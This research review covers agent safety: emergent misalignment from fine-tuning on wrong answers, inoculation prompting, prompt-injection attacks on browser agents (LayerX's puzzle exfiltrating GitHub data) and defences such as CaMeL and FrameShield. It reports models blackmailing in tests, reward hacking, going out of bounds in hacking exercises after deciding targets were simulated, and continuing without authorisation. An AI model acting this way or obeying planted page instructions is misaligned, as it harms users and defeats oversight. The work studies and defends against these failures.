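Adding realism to a simulation could raise one model's measured rate of misbehaviour and lower another's, as in this example with invented rates. One model suspects a test in half its runs. It misbehaves in 2% of those and in 10% of the runs it takes as real, so its measured rate is 6%, which understates the 10%. Another model thinks it is playing a game in half its runs. It misbehaves in 30% of those but in only 2% of the runs it takes as real, so its measured rate is 16%, eight times the 2%.

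Even if a test correctly estimates how often a model misbehaves when it believes the situation is real, the estimate applies only to the situation tested. Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of 100 runs of a single scenario, which researchers had repeatedly revised to make misconduct more likely. In May 2026 The Jerusalem Post misreported this as blackmail and other misconduct in up to 96% of tested scenarios. The result shows that Opus 4 could choose blackmail under extreme pressure, but gives almost no indication of how often it would do so in an ordinary office. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic described four further kinds of misconduct in simulations, including covertly changing code and helping users commit fraud, and reasonably called them early warning signs.

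A model that misbehaves only in situations it thinks are unreal can still be dangerous, because it may misjudge which situations are real. When Souly and colleagues asked models whether a coding session had been an evaluation, the models said yes about as often for real sessions as for matching simulated ones. Most of those sessions would have given a model little chance to do harm. The risk is greater in work that looks like a game or an exercise, such as security testing or trading against rival agents, where a model might mistake real targets and customers for simulated ones.

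## Does training on wrong answers leave a lasting effect?

Training on wrong answers can leave a lasting effect, even when the answers are harmless. In a November 2026 experiment, a model trained on badly wrong solutions to school maths problems then gave misaligned answers to more than 60% of unrelated questions. But in similar experiments, the effect largely disappeared from ordinary conversation when the training examples showed the user asking for the bad answers. This suggests that the effect isn't simply a result of exposure to falsehood wearing down a model's judgement.

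Playing a game doesn't change a model's weights, so an agent that plays LayerX's puzzle starts its next session without the false rule, unless it kept notes or its maker later trained it on the transcript. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, does change the weights. It makes the answers in the examples more likely, and the new weights affect every later conversation, including ones unrelated to the examples.

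### From bad code to bad advice

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. They then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as how to make money quickly. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% when the questions resembled coding tasks. The misaligned models praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Models trained on secure code did not.

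Insecure code can hurt whoever runs it, so training on it is different from training on a harmless false rule. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, car maintenance, science and maths. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions for each field, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and counted a response as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

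All the sets of wrong answers, including the maths, caused about the same amount of misalignment, and all caused more than insecure code did. Training on correct answers caused none. When a user needed money, GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about cars told them to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit cash.

LayerX's puzzle accepted wrong answers but didn't provide any to copy. Wang and colleagues tested something similar by training o3-mini through reinforcement learning, with an automatic grader that scored bad answers higher. The model became more misaligned as training went on, although it received only scores. One version wrote in its reasoning that it had a "bad boy persona". The bad answers were insecure code or wrong advice on health, law and cars, so the experiment doesn't show what rewarding wrong sums would do.

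To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that broke the model's activity down into 2.1 million separate features. They looked for features that became more active after training on wrong answers, then tested the most likely candidates by strengthening or weakening them. A "toxic persona" feature, normally active on quotes from morally dubious characters, had the strongest effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. The researchers think GPT-4o had learned many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthened the bad ones because such characters would give wrong answers.

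Several of the other influential features related to sarcasm or fiction. Training on obviously wrong advice strengthened a feature for sarcasm in fiction and led to more absurd answers. Some of these models may therefore have learned to play a joking character as well as a malicious one. Joke advice about health can still hurt someone who believes it.

Visible misalignment appeared only once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were wrong. It was also easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%.

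### Wrong sums and false facts

Not all wrong maths has this effect. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,039 poor answers that people had written to maths questions. Once the researchers excluded versions that had become incoherent, the model gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. People who get a sum wrong are usually trying to get it right, whereas the synthetic answers came from a model told to be wrong.

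*Knowingly Wrong* (2026), by Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, cites a worse result from *Persona vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, in which training on invalid solutions to maths problems made models more inclined to evil. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as dishonesty.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then tested whether it matters how wrong the answers are. They had a model write wrong answers to questions about maths, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, and rewrite each answer three times to make it worse. They sorted the results into five levels of wrongness and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each. For one maths problem whose answer was 108, a mildly wrong solution ended with 110, while a badly wrong one got most of the problem's figures wrong and ended with 240. One of the worst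 trivia answers had the Eiffel Tower floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

Models trained on mildly wrong maths gave misaligned answers 4% of the time, and those trained on the worst maths did so more than 60% of the time. The other three subjects showed the same trend. In section 3, purely logical falsehoods had little effect when they appeared only in a prompt, so training a model on such material may be much riskier than including it in a prompt.

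Wang and colleagues found, by contrast, that training on subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than training on obviously wrong advice. Their scoring may explain some of the disagreement. It counted absurd answers as incoherent instead of misaligned, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers. A subtle error in health advice may also look more malicious than a ridiculous one.

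After training on the worst answers, Qwen wrote equally wrong answers to new questions. But when it had to choose from a list, it still gave the true answer the highest probability. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this conflict between what the model writes and what it treats as true causes the misalignment. But the results would look much the same if very wrong answers resembled deliberate lies and the model had learned to behave like a liar.

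A second experiment changed one fact at a time, such as the result of the Brexit referendum. For each of 12 facts, the researchers used a model to generate two sets of false answers. For the first set, they instructed the model to answer incorrectly and never admit it. For the second set, in the Brexit case, they told it as fact that Britain had voted to remain and described the consequences. They then removed both instructions and trained Qwen on only the questions and answers.

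The answers from the coherent false world caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. An adventure in which fire heals resembles that world, whereas LayerX's puzzle only required wrong sums, so training on the adventure might make a model less malicious than training on the puzzle. But the coherent answers also left most of the models believing the false fact. A model that believed fire heals could give terrible advice about a burning sleeve even if it meant well.

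The wording of the two sets also differed enough for a simple word-count program to tell them apart, so traces of a dishonest tone may explain some of the gap. Ordinary safety filters rarely flagged either set. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any set of false facts, although it and a second filter caught 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

Misaligned answers to open questions didn't reliably come with weaker refusals. For two of the facts, the researchers also gave the models 313 harmful requests. On a scale where higher means more harmful, all four scores were close to zero. The model trained on the false Brexit result scored 0.042 and its truthful counterpart 0.020, while the model trained on a false claim about German cannabis law scored 0.018 and its truthful counterpart 0.038.

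### Cheating at harmless tasks

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Mia Taylor and colleagues, found that models trained to cheat at harmless tasks, such as writing poetry, became misaligned on unrelated subjects. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, reproduced this result and found no such effect from training on similar examples without the cheating.

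OpenAI's results were milder. Wang and colleagues tested a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks, and found no misaligned answers on their main test. But it was more likely than a version trained under a stricter grader to give confident answers that depended on tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal. The main test used a strict definition of misalignment, which may be why the two studies disagree.

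Chat tests may also miss the problem. Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid studied models that had learned to cheat in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its products. Further safety training removed the misalignment from chat, but Dubiński and colleagues report that up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models acted as agents.

### Which wrong answers matter most

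Some wrong answers do much more damage than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, on 5,900 pieces of wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Judges rated more than 95% of its answers as aligned before training and more than 40% as misaligned afterwards. Models did worse on safety questions, such as how to put out a pan of burning oil, than on questions about their opinions, probably because the training examples were also advice.

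To estimate how much each example contributed, the researchers compared two directions in which the model's weights could change:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here, a is the change that training on one example would cause, and b is the change that would make misaligned answers more likely. A score near 1 means the example pushes the model towards misalignment, and a negative score means it pushes the model away from it. A version that also accounts for how the weights affect one another worked slightly better.

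The researchers then retrained the model several times, each time removing a fifth of the career advice chosen in a different way. About 45% of the model's answers had been misaligned before. Removing the most influential examples lowered this to about 40%, and removing the least influential ones raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference, and neither did removing the fifth that a safety classifier rated most harmful.

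The influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more plainly wrong, which fits the finding that training on maths answers does more damage when the answers are more wrong. But these traits explained only part of the examples' influence, and Paulo and colleagues don't know what explains the rest. The ranking of examples by influence also differed between models, so game transcripts that were safe for training one model might not be safe for another.

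### Wrong answers given with permission

Betley's team ran another version of the original experiment in which they kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on computer security. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, which is hard to explain with any simple theory of erosion. Betley's team suggested that insecure code implies malicious intent when it is given to someone who wanted safe code, but not when a teacher asked for it.

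Inoculation prompting applies the same idea deliberately. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues illustrated this by training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned to do both. When every example came with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English.

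They then tried a single line describing the model as a malicious, evil assistant, which greatly reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code and by cheating. The line also worked against misalignment caused by examples in which the model professed unpopular but harmless tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, so they wrote insecure code without becoming broadly malicious.

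In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four other problems. In one, they trained the small model Gemma 2B on conversations in which the user's answer to a maths problem was always correct, which taught it to agree with wrong answers as well. Telling the model during training that the user was correct reduced this habit. An instruction to "behave" as if the answer was correct worked much better than one to "respond" as if it was.

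Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning experiments, and that the company had begun using it to train Claude.

### What can bring the behaviour back

These reductions come from tests without the permissive instruction. Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment often returned when a prompt resembled the training examples. GPT-4.1, trained on insecure code for teaching, gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the questions came with a note about preparing class materials, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, even though the note stated that the answer would contain no deliberate errors. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

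One of their experiments closely resembles a game with false rules. They fine-tuned models on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction describing the model as giving such answers on purpose, "as if playing a game", and as accurate and helpful about everything else. They then restored the instruction and asked questions unrelated to trivia. For GPT-4.1 they used a shorter instruction that didn't mention a game. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

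| Model | After training on another model's wrong answers | After training on its own wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (no mention of a game) | 21.6 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1 | 15.1 |

Before training on wrong answers, the game instruction produced no misaligned answers from DeepSeek or Qwen. After the training, the same instruction led to bad behaviour on other subjects, even though it limited wrong answers to trivia.

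A prompt that means the opposite of the training prompt can also bring out the trained behaviour. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to answer personal questions as Adolf Hitler would, under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. It identified itself as Hitler nearly every time with that instruction and almost never without it. When told never to adopt an unexpected character, it also identified itself as Hitler in a substantial share of answers, though the results varied widely between training runs.

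Later research also found that prompts can bring suppressed behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt revives more of the behaviour when the model's internal activity is closer to what the original instruction produces. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied the method earlier in training and used an invented word to mark the bad examples. Instructions containing that word often brought the misbehaviour back, even when they negated the word. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a possible fix, which puts the instruction back and trains the model to answer as it would without it.

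Mixing bad examples with good ones can hide the problem in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Retraining on good examples also left some misalignment. After 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations, a model trained on insecure code still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when the prompt looked like code.

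A model trained on games that reward wrong answers might therefore pass every ordinary safety test but misbehave when a web page looks like one of those games. This is an extrapolation, because these experiments measured answers to questions, not what agents did in a browser.

### Why the same frame can protect and expose

Permission during training makes a model behave better later, while permission during use, as in the role-plays in section 5, can make it behave worse. That may be partly because developers remove the permission before anyone uses the model, whereas an attacker keeps it in the context while making the harmful request.

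Tan and colleagues explain the protection by how surprising the bad answer is. Training changes a model more when the example answer was unlikely to begin with. If the model gives an answer probability p, the usual measure of error is

loss = −ln p

A wrong answer with a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6, so training on it strongly raises its probability. If an instruction to answer wrongly has already raised the probability to 90%, the loss is only 0.1 and training changes the model little. On this account, the frame that the instruction sets up protects the model in training and helps an attacker for the same reason: it makes the bad answer likely while it is present.

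Several results support this. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally gave better protection, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. Dubiński and colleagues sorted wrong trivia answers by how unlikely DeepSeek had been to write them. Under the game instruction, training on the least surprising answers led to misaligned answers 0.2% of the time, compared with 8.7% for some of the most surprising. But surprise can't explain everything, because in a fifth case Wichers and colleagues used a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, and their prompts protected against cheating even though none had produced any before training.

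Another explanation is that the frame changes what the bad behaviour implies about the model's character. A model that gives wrong answers to someone who wants the truth is acting like a liar, but if the person asked for wrong answers, it is acting like an obliging assistant. MacDiarmid's team similarly proposed that the model learns from its original training text to associate cheating with being bad in general, and that permission breaks this association. This explains the teaching experiment well. It also explains the strange results with unpopular tastes, if the model associates odd preferences with odd or hostile characters. It explains less well why misalignment returns under an instruction that forbids it.

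Less comfortingly, the model may still learn the bad behaviour but tie it to the permissive wording. The prompts with opposite meanings support this, since they share little with the original instruction except words. But the model doesn't tie the behaviour to just any text. Tan and colleagues found that neither a meaningless tag nor a bland remark about programming gave useful protection against misalignment from training on insecure code. The instruction's meaning seems to matter during training, but afterwards a prompt that only loosely resembles it can be enough to set off the behaviour.

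These explanations can all be partly true, but none of them implies that a permissive frame is safe while it is still in the context. So the success of inoculation prompting is no reason to expect an agent to be safer during a game like LayerX's.

### Training on games of deception

In some games, players are allowed to deceive each other because the rules require it. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen models on three hidden-role games, where some players conceal which side they are on. The trained agents more often framed players they knew to be innocent. On AI-LieDar, a separate test of deception, they told fewer outright lies but concealed more and gave more evasive answers.

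The training changed how the models deceived people outside the games, but this description alone doesn't show whether they became less honest overall. Their skill at deception also didn't carry over well. Against an unfamiliar opponent, they won 37.5% of games as the hidden side both before and after the training.

Comparable evidence about invented physics, such as fire that heals, is hard to find. The false facts in *Knowingly Wrong* were about topics such as Brexit and whether Pluto is a planet, where a mistaken belief is unlikely to cause physical injury.

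## What keeps a game's rules from reaching real actions?

The most dependable defences limit what an agent can reach or send, so they work even when the agent believes that everything it sees is part of a game. Several of them would have stopped LayerX's theft. Training and instructions make an agent harder to fool, but attackers and the models themselves have bypassed both. The strictest limits have serious drawbacks, and some would prevent an agent from playing most web games.

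Inoculation prompting, limits on persona drift and instructions to put safety first change a model's general behaviour. The defences in this section apply more directly when playing a game would involve a real action.

### Training an agent to ignore planted instructions

An agent may copy a password simply because that is the next step on the page. Training can teach it that a web page has no authority to set its tasks. This mainly helps in cases where the agent doesn't recognise the harm.

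OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one way to train an agent to resist planted instructions. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack its browser agent. The attacker drafts an instruction, a simulator predicts how the agent would reason and act on reading it, and the attacker uses the result to revise the draft. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked. In one successful attack, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and an email in the inbox led the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead.

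In December 2025, about seven weeks after LayerX reported its puzzle, OpenAI announced that all Atlas users had received an agent trained this way. But OpenAI says it made the update in response to attacks that its own system discovered, so the update may not be the fix listed in LayerX's table.

This kind of training doesn't interrupt the user, but it only makes failures less likely. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing* (Cohen, 2025) found that AI browsers and assistants blocked simple attacks, but even the best failed in 58% to 74% of cases by the tenth adapted attempt.

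A developer can also screen pages for planted instructions before the agent relies on them, but screening can keep the agent from finishing its task. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Under attack, GPT-4o completed 60.9% of its users' tasks with no defence and 32.0% with a detector, probably because the detector stopped work or removed text that the task needed. Repeating the user's request raised the figure to 69.9%. These numbers measure finished tasks, not blocked attacks, and some tasks were impossible because the planted text had replaced information the agent needed.

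### Checking whether a setting is real

An agent could check whether its surroundings are real before relying on the belief that they aren't. This check addresses mistakes about stakes, but it wouldn't have stopped Opus 4.7, which already knew it was attacking a real company.

A check also helps only if the agent interprets the results fairly. The research model in section 6 tested its internet connection at length and still concluded that it was a replica. When Anthropic re-ran that part of the transcript, the model made the same mistake 75% of the time. A separate copy of the model, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to the real internet, compared with 31% for the original. More testing would probably not have helped much, because the model already had good evidence and misread it.

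Anthropic then showed the research model only unmistakable evidence that the internet was real. The model attacked none of the targets, but in every re-run it began looking for other targets that might be simulated. The researchers also asked the model whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers but still continued with the task in 210 of those 225, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing its plan.

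Having the agent check whether it has permission may be better, since Opus 4.7 admitted it had none when researchers asked who had authorised it. A developer could require an agent to name the person who authorised each new target, which would help whether or not the agent believed the target was real.

The effect of instructions like this fades quickly, however. The share of re-runs in which Mythos 5 stopped fell from 90% to 55% when one of its own turns followed the scope reminder described in section 6. The software around an agent could repeat the reminder before every risky action, but it would first have to identify which actions were risky.

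Training can have a more lasting effect. The impossible exercises that Anthropic left out of Mythos 5's training also address discounting of harm, because they teach a model to accept failure instead of pushing past a limit. Anthropic later continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with a wider set of these exercises. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The released Mythos 5, trained from the same starting point without the extra exercises, scored about 4.1. Anthropic had worried that such exercises made the model lazy, but it no longer thinks they were a major cause of laziness.

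Anthropic's newer models behave better than Mythos 5, but they are still unreliable. In simulated hacking exercises whose only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct, which probably raised these rates. In every harmful run, the model had concluded that something about the situation was fake. In 24% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the computer systems were real but decided the people were bots or actors. Checking only whether the model thought the systems were real would have missed those cases.

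### Separating a request from its framing

Another approach is to look for the frame itself. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, distinguish a prompt's goal, such as hotwiring a car, from its framing, such as a scene in a film. They assume that the framing leaves the benefits and harms of the goal unchanged but alters how much weight the model gives them. With one benefit and one harm, their formula becomes

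total = w₁ × benefit − w₂ × harm

The model complies if the weighted benefit minus the weighted harm is above a threshold. Suppose the benefit is 4, the harm is 6 and the threshold is 0. With both weights at 1, the total is −2 and the model refuses. If a film scene halves the weight on harm, the total is 4 − 3 = 1 and the model complies. This is the simplest form of discounting harm, but the researchers assumed the formula and didn't measure any weights.

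To separate a prompt's goal from its framing, Farzam and colleagues assembled 6,269 prompts, many of which shared a goal but differed in framing, or shared a framing but differed in goal. The researchers then trained a small network to turn a language model's activations into two lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. The training rewarded the network for producing similar goal lists from prompts with the same goal, and similar framing lists from prompts with the same framing. It also penalised overlap between the lists and required the two together to hold enough information to reconstruct the original activations.

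Their detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing list. It first learns from about 1,200 harmless prompts how ordinary framings vary. It then ignores the directions in which they vary most and measures how unusual a new prompt is in the remaining ones:

score = z₁² + z₂² + … + zₖ²

Each z is the number of standard deviations between the prompt and the average harmless prompt in one direction. A prompt with distances of 1, 2 and 3 scores 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. FrameShield flags a prompt that scores higher than 95% of harmless prompts.

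Farzam and colleagues tested two versions of the detector on eight open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. The version that reads the most informative layer was more accurate on every model than JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads activations. It classified 74% to 94% of prompts correctly, compared with 59% to 75% for JBShield. The version that reads the last layer was more accurate than JBShield on seven models but much less accurate on Llama 2 7B (58% against 73%).

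The separation between goal and framing is far from complete. In Llama 3 8B, framing accounted for 22% of the variation in the framing list and the goal for 18%, so the detector may partly be responding to the subject of a request. The threshold also flags about one harmless prompt in 20, which is a problem in ordinary use. If 10 of every 10,000 messages were jailbreaks and the detector caught 8 of them, it would also flag about 500 harmless messages, so fewer than 2% of the messages it flagged would be jailbreaks.

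FrameShield might wrongly flag games and fiction most often, since it looks for unusual framings and an adventure in which fire heals is unusual. Because it ignores a request's goal, it can in principle detect harmful requests on subjects it has never seen, but it could still miss a new attack whose framing resembles ordinary prompts.

### Asking the user first

LayerX recommends that an agent ask for confirmation before it reads anything in a logged-in account, including email, code repositories and password managers. This could prevent all three failures, because the decision would be made by a person who knows the account is real and hasn't just been taught false rules such as 2 + 2 = 5.

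OpenAI says its agent pauses for confirmation before sensitive steps such as completing a purchase. LayerX wants the pause to come earlier, before the agent reads private data, because stolen text can leave through an ordinary web form without any purchase or email.

Permission prompts may fail because people click "approve" out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. More worryingly, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to Hyrax, a website that summarised Anthropic's results. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier stopped 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline.

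Anthropic responded by making automatic review the default for most of its plans. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents this as a way to avoid approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic benefits from the comparison because it sells the product with the classifier, but the decline over a session is to be expected of anyone answering the same question 50 times.

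The results may not apply equally to LayerX's proposal. A coding agent constantly asks to run technical commands, but a request to copy data from GitHub would stand out during an arithmetic puzzle, which should never need a user's work account. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the coding agent shows them, which suggests that they read a plan more carefully than a single command. A browser could state both what it will copy and where the copy will go. It could also ask rarely, because users would soon learn to ignore an agent that asks before opening every page.

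### Noticing when a game asks for something real

LayerX also recommends context checks, in which an agent raises an alarm when its situation starts to contradict reality, especially if it reads on a page that normal rules don't apply. This would help an agent that was mistaken about the stakes. But every game with a false rule contradicts reality, so an agent that raised an alarm each time would be frustrating to play with and nearly useless to a novelist. A check for particular phrases would also miss games where players learn the false rule by having correct answers marked wrong, as in LayerX's puzzle.

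A narrower check would ignore the false rule and respond only when a request in the game would affect a real account, a real file or another person. The agent could play for hours as if fire heals, then stop if a wizard in the game asked for a password. Most games never involve such a request, so the check would rarely interrupt players.

If the same agent does the checking, though, it may already believe, because of the game, that the password is only a prop. Google says Chrome uses a separate model for a related purpose, a "user alignment critic" that reviews the agent's proposed actions without seeing untrusted web content. According to 9to5Google, the critic sees only a description of each action and can veto one that doesn't serve the user's goal. The agent then makes a new plan, and after repeated failures it returns control to the user.

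A web page can't directly influence a critic that never reads it. But the critic then has less information about why an action might be necessary, so it could block a useful action or approve a harmful one that is described innocently. It also needs a clear goal from the user. It can check a visit to GitHub against "solve this puzzle", but it has almost nothing to check against if the user says "do whatever the page needs".

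### Limiting what the agent can reach

LayerX's third recommendation is to let users set what an agent may do in each session, with restrictive defaults. Such limits don't depend on the agent's beliefs, so they can block the results of any of the three failures.

Chrome applies a similar limit by site, which Google Cloud describes as restricting the agent to sites strictly relevant to its current task. It is hard to decide which sites are relevant. An agent booking a holiday may need an airline, a hotel and the user's calendar, while a person researching a medical condition may not know which sites will be useful until they have read the first few. If the agent can add to the list of allowed sites after reading a hostile page, text on that page may persuade the agent to add the page's own site.

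Atlas offered a simpler safeguard, a logged-out mode in which the agent could use the web without the user's accounts. OpenAI advised using it whenever a task didn't require them. Willison quotes OpenAI's security chief as recommending logged-in mode mainly for well-defined actions on very trusted sites. A logged-out agent can't do tasks that need an account, such as answering email. LayerX advises people to decide which accounts an agent can see and to revoke its access afterwards, which is sensible but easy to forget.

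Willison worries that several layers of protection can create a false sense of security if each only makes an attack harder, because somebody will still get through. This is a good objection to stacking more filters and training, but it applies less to logged-out browsing, because an attacker can't persuade an agent to use a logged-in session it doesn't have.

### Keeping page text from choosing actions

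A more ambitious approach lets an agent use private accounts but prevents web pages from controlling what it does with them. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It divides an agent into two models (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). The planning model sees the user's request but no untrusted text. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to use and in what order. The quarantined model reads the emails or web pages and returns information to the program, but cannot use the tools that act on that information.

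Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague. The planner writes the steps for finding the notes, summarising them and sending the result. If the notes contain an instruction to email somebody else and the quarantined model follows it, the worst result is a bad summary, because that model can't add another email to the program.

A bad summary can still be dangerous. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor to CaMeL that checks plans before they run, points out that separating the two models doesn't stop an attacker from changing the data passed to a correctly chosen tool. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with its source and permitted recipients, and checks those labels before using a tool. An ordinary sandbox only restricts which parts of a computer or network an agent can use. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains, a sandbox that allows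 email can't distinguish a legitimate message from one that leaks private data.

These protections can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database. One agent included the planted text in a request to another, which treated the request as coming from its user. Its planner therefore read the planted instruction and sent private data to an outsider. To prevent this, the researchers sent trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own, and 0.0% with separate channels. The protection made the agents somewhat less useful, but the loss tended to be smaller with more capable models.

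Agents that use a browser are harder to protect this way than agents with a fixed set of tools, because the planner has to write its program before seeing the screen, and a website might show a login page, a cookie notice or an error. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner prepare for many possibilities. Its programs averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 on AgentDojo.

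Foerster and colleagues report that their design kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance, but that figure allows five attempts at each task. On 109 computer tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the protection, the protected version succeeded on the first attempt 28.4% of the time. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. Current models plan much better, so they might lose less, but these are still large drawbacks for everyday browsing.

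The design also left a gap that the researchers call branch steering. A page can't add a new step, but it can mislead the quarantined model about which of the planned steps applies. For example, if the program includes closing cookie notices, the agent may click an advertisement that looks like one. Foerster and colleagues tested two ways of double-checking what the quarantined model saw, and attacks got past both. Rules about who may receive data are also harder to apply to clicks, because a click at a point on the screen could open a menu or delete a file.

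*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) places the limits further from the model. It uses seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core software that controls what other programs can access), to restrict which functions an agent can call. One of its tests replaces the agent with a script that acts as an attacker in full control. This is a useful way to test any of these limits, because the result doesn't depend on how hard the agent is to fool.

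### The puzzle with the agent fully taken in

LayerX's puzzle can be judged the same way. An agent that has completely accepted the game would treat the user's GitHub account as another room in the dungeon and follow any instruction on the page.

| Defence | Would it stop the theft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training, or a check by the agent itself | No | The agent has already accepted the game |
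| Framing detector on the user's request | No | The request to solve a puzzle is harmless |
| Confirmation before reading GitHub | If the user says no | The agent can't continue alone |
| Logged-out browsing | Yes | The agent can't open private pages |
| Limits on sites | Yes, if the page can't change them | The puzzle doesn't need GitHub |
| Plan written before the page loads | Probably | The plan has no reason to include GitHub |
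| Limits on who may receive private data | Yes | The puzzle's site isn't an approved recipient |

Limits on which sites an agent can visit must cover the page where it ends up as well as the first address. The puzzle sent the agent to what looked like another page of the game, which then redirected to GitHub. A browser that checked only the first address would not have detected the redirect, and neither would a critic that reviewed only that address before each action.

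A plan written in advance might have the agent read each question, enter an answer and repeat. If the page then called for text from elsewhere, the quarantined model could only return another answer. This would prevent the theft, but the agent would also fail to win. Foerster and colleagues note that designs of this type have trouble whenever untrusted text specifies the steps of a task, as it does in most web games. If the planner allowed for this by adding a step to follow any link the game provided, the page could again direct the agent to GitHub.

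Limits on who may receive private data seem best suited to stopping this attack, because the agent would be unable to hand over the login details whatever game rules it accepted. But they wouldn't stop the agent from deleting the repository as part of a puzzle. Preventing that would also require a limit on changing or deleting files.

### Safer test environments

The hacking exercises in section 6 can't rely on an agent refusing to attack, because attacking is the task. They need boundaries that hold even when the agent mistakes a real company for a practice target.

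Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of outside organisations that test its models without the usual safeguards against hacking. By default, the test environment should have no internet access and no outside connection except to the model. Testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close human supervision, and confirm that the exercise has a solution.

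The last of these is partly a defence against discounting. Agents in several of the incidents went out of bounds after their intended task had become impossible, and they have less reason to do so when the task is solvable. Anthropic's list doesn't include an option to quit without penalty, although the research model readily took that option in re-runs.

Anthropic also asks testers to state which systems and actions are in scope, and to phrase the limits as instructions. If somebody leaves a connection open, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies, but the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the agent a reason to think that any website it reaches must be simulated. Writing the rules this way takes little effort and can help agents avoid mistakes about whether their actions have real consequences.

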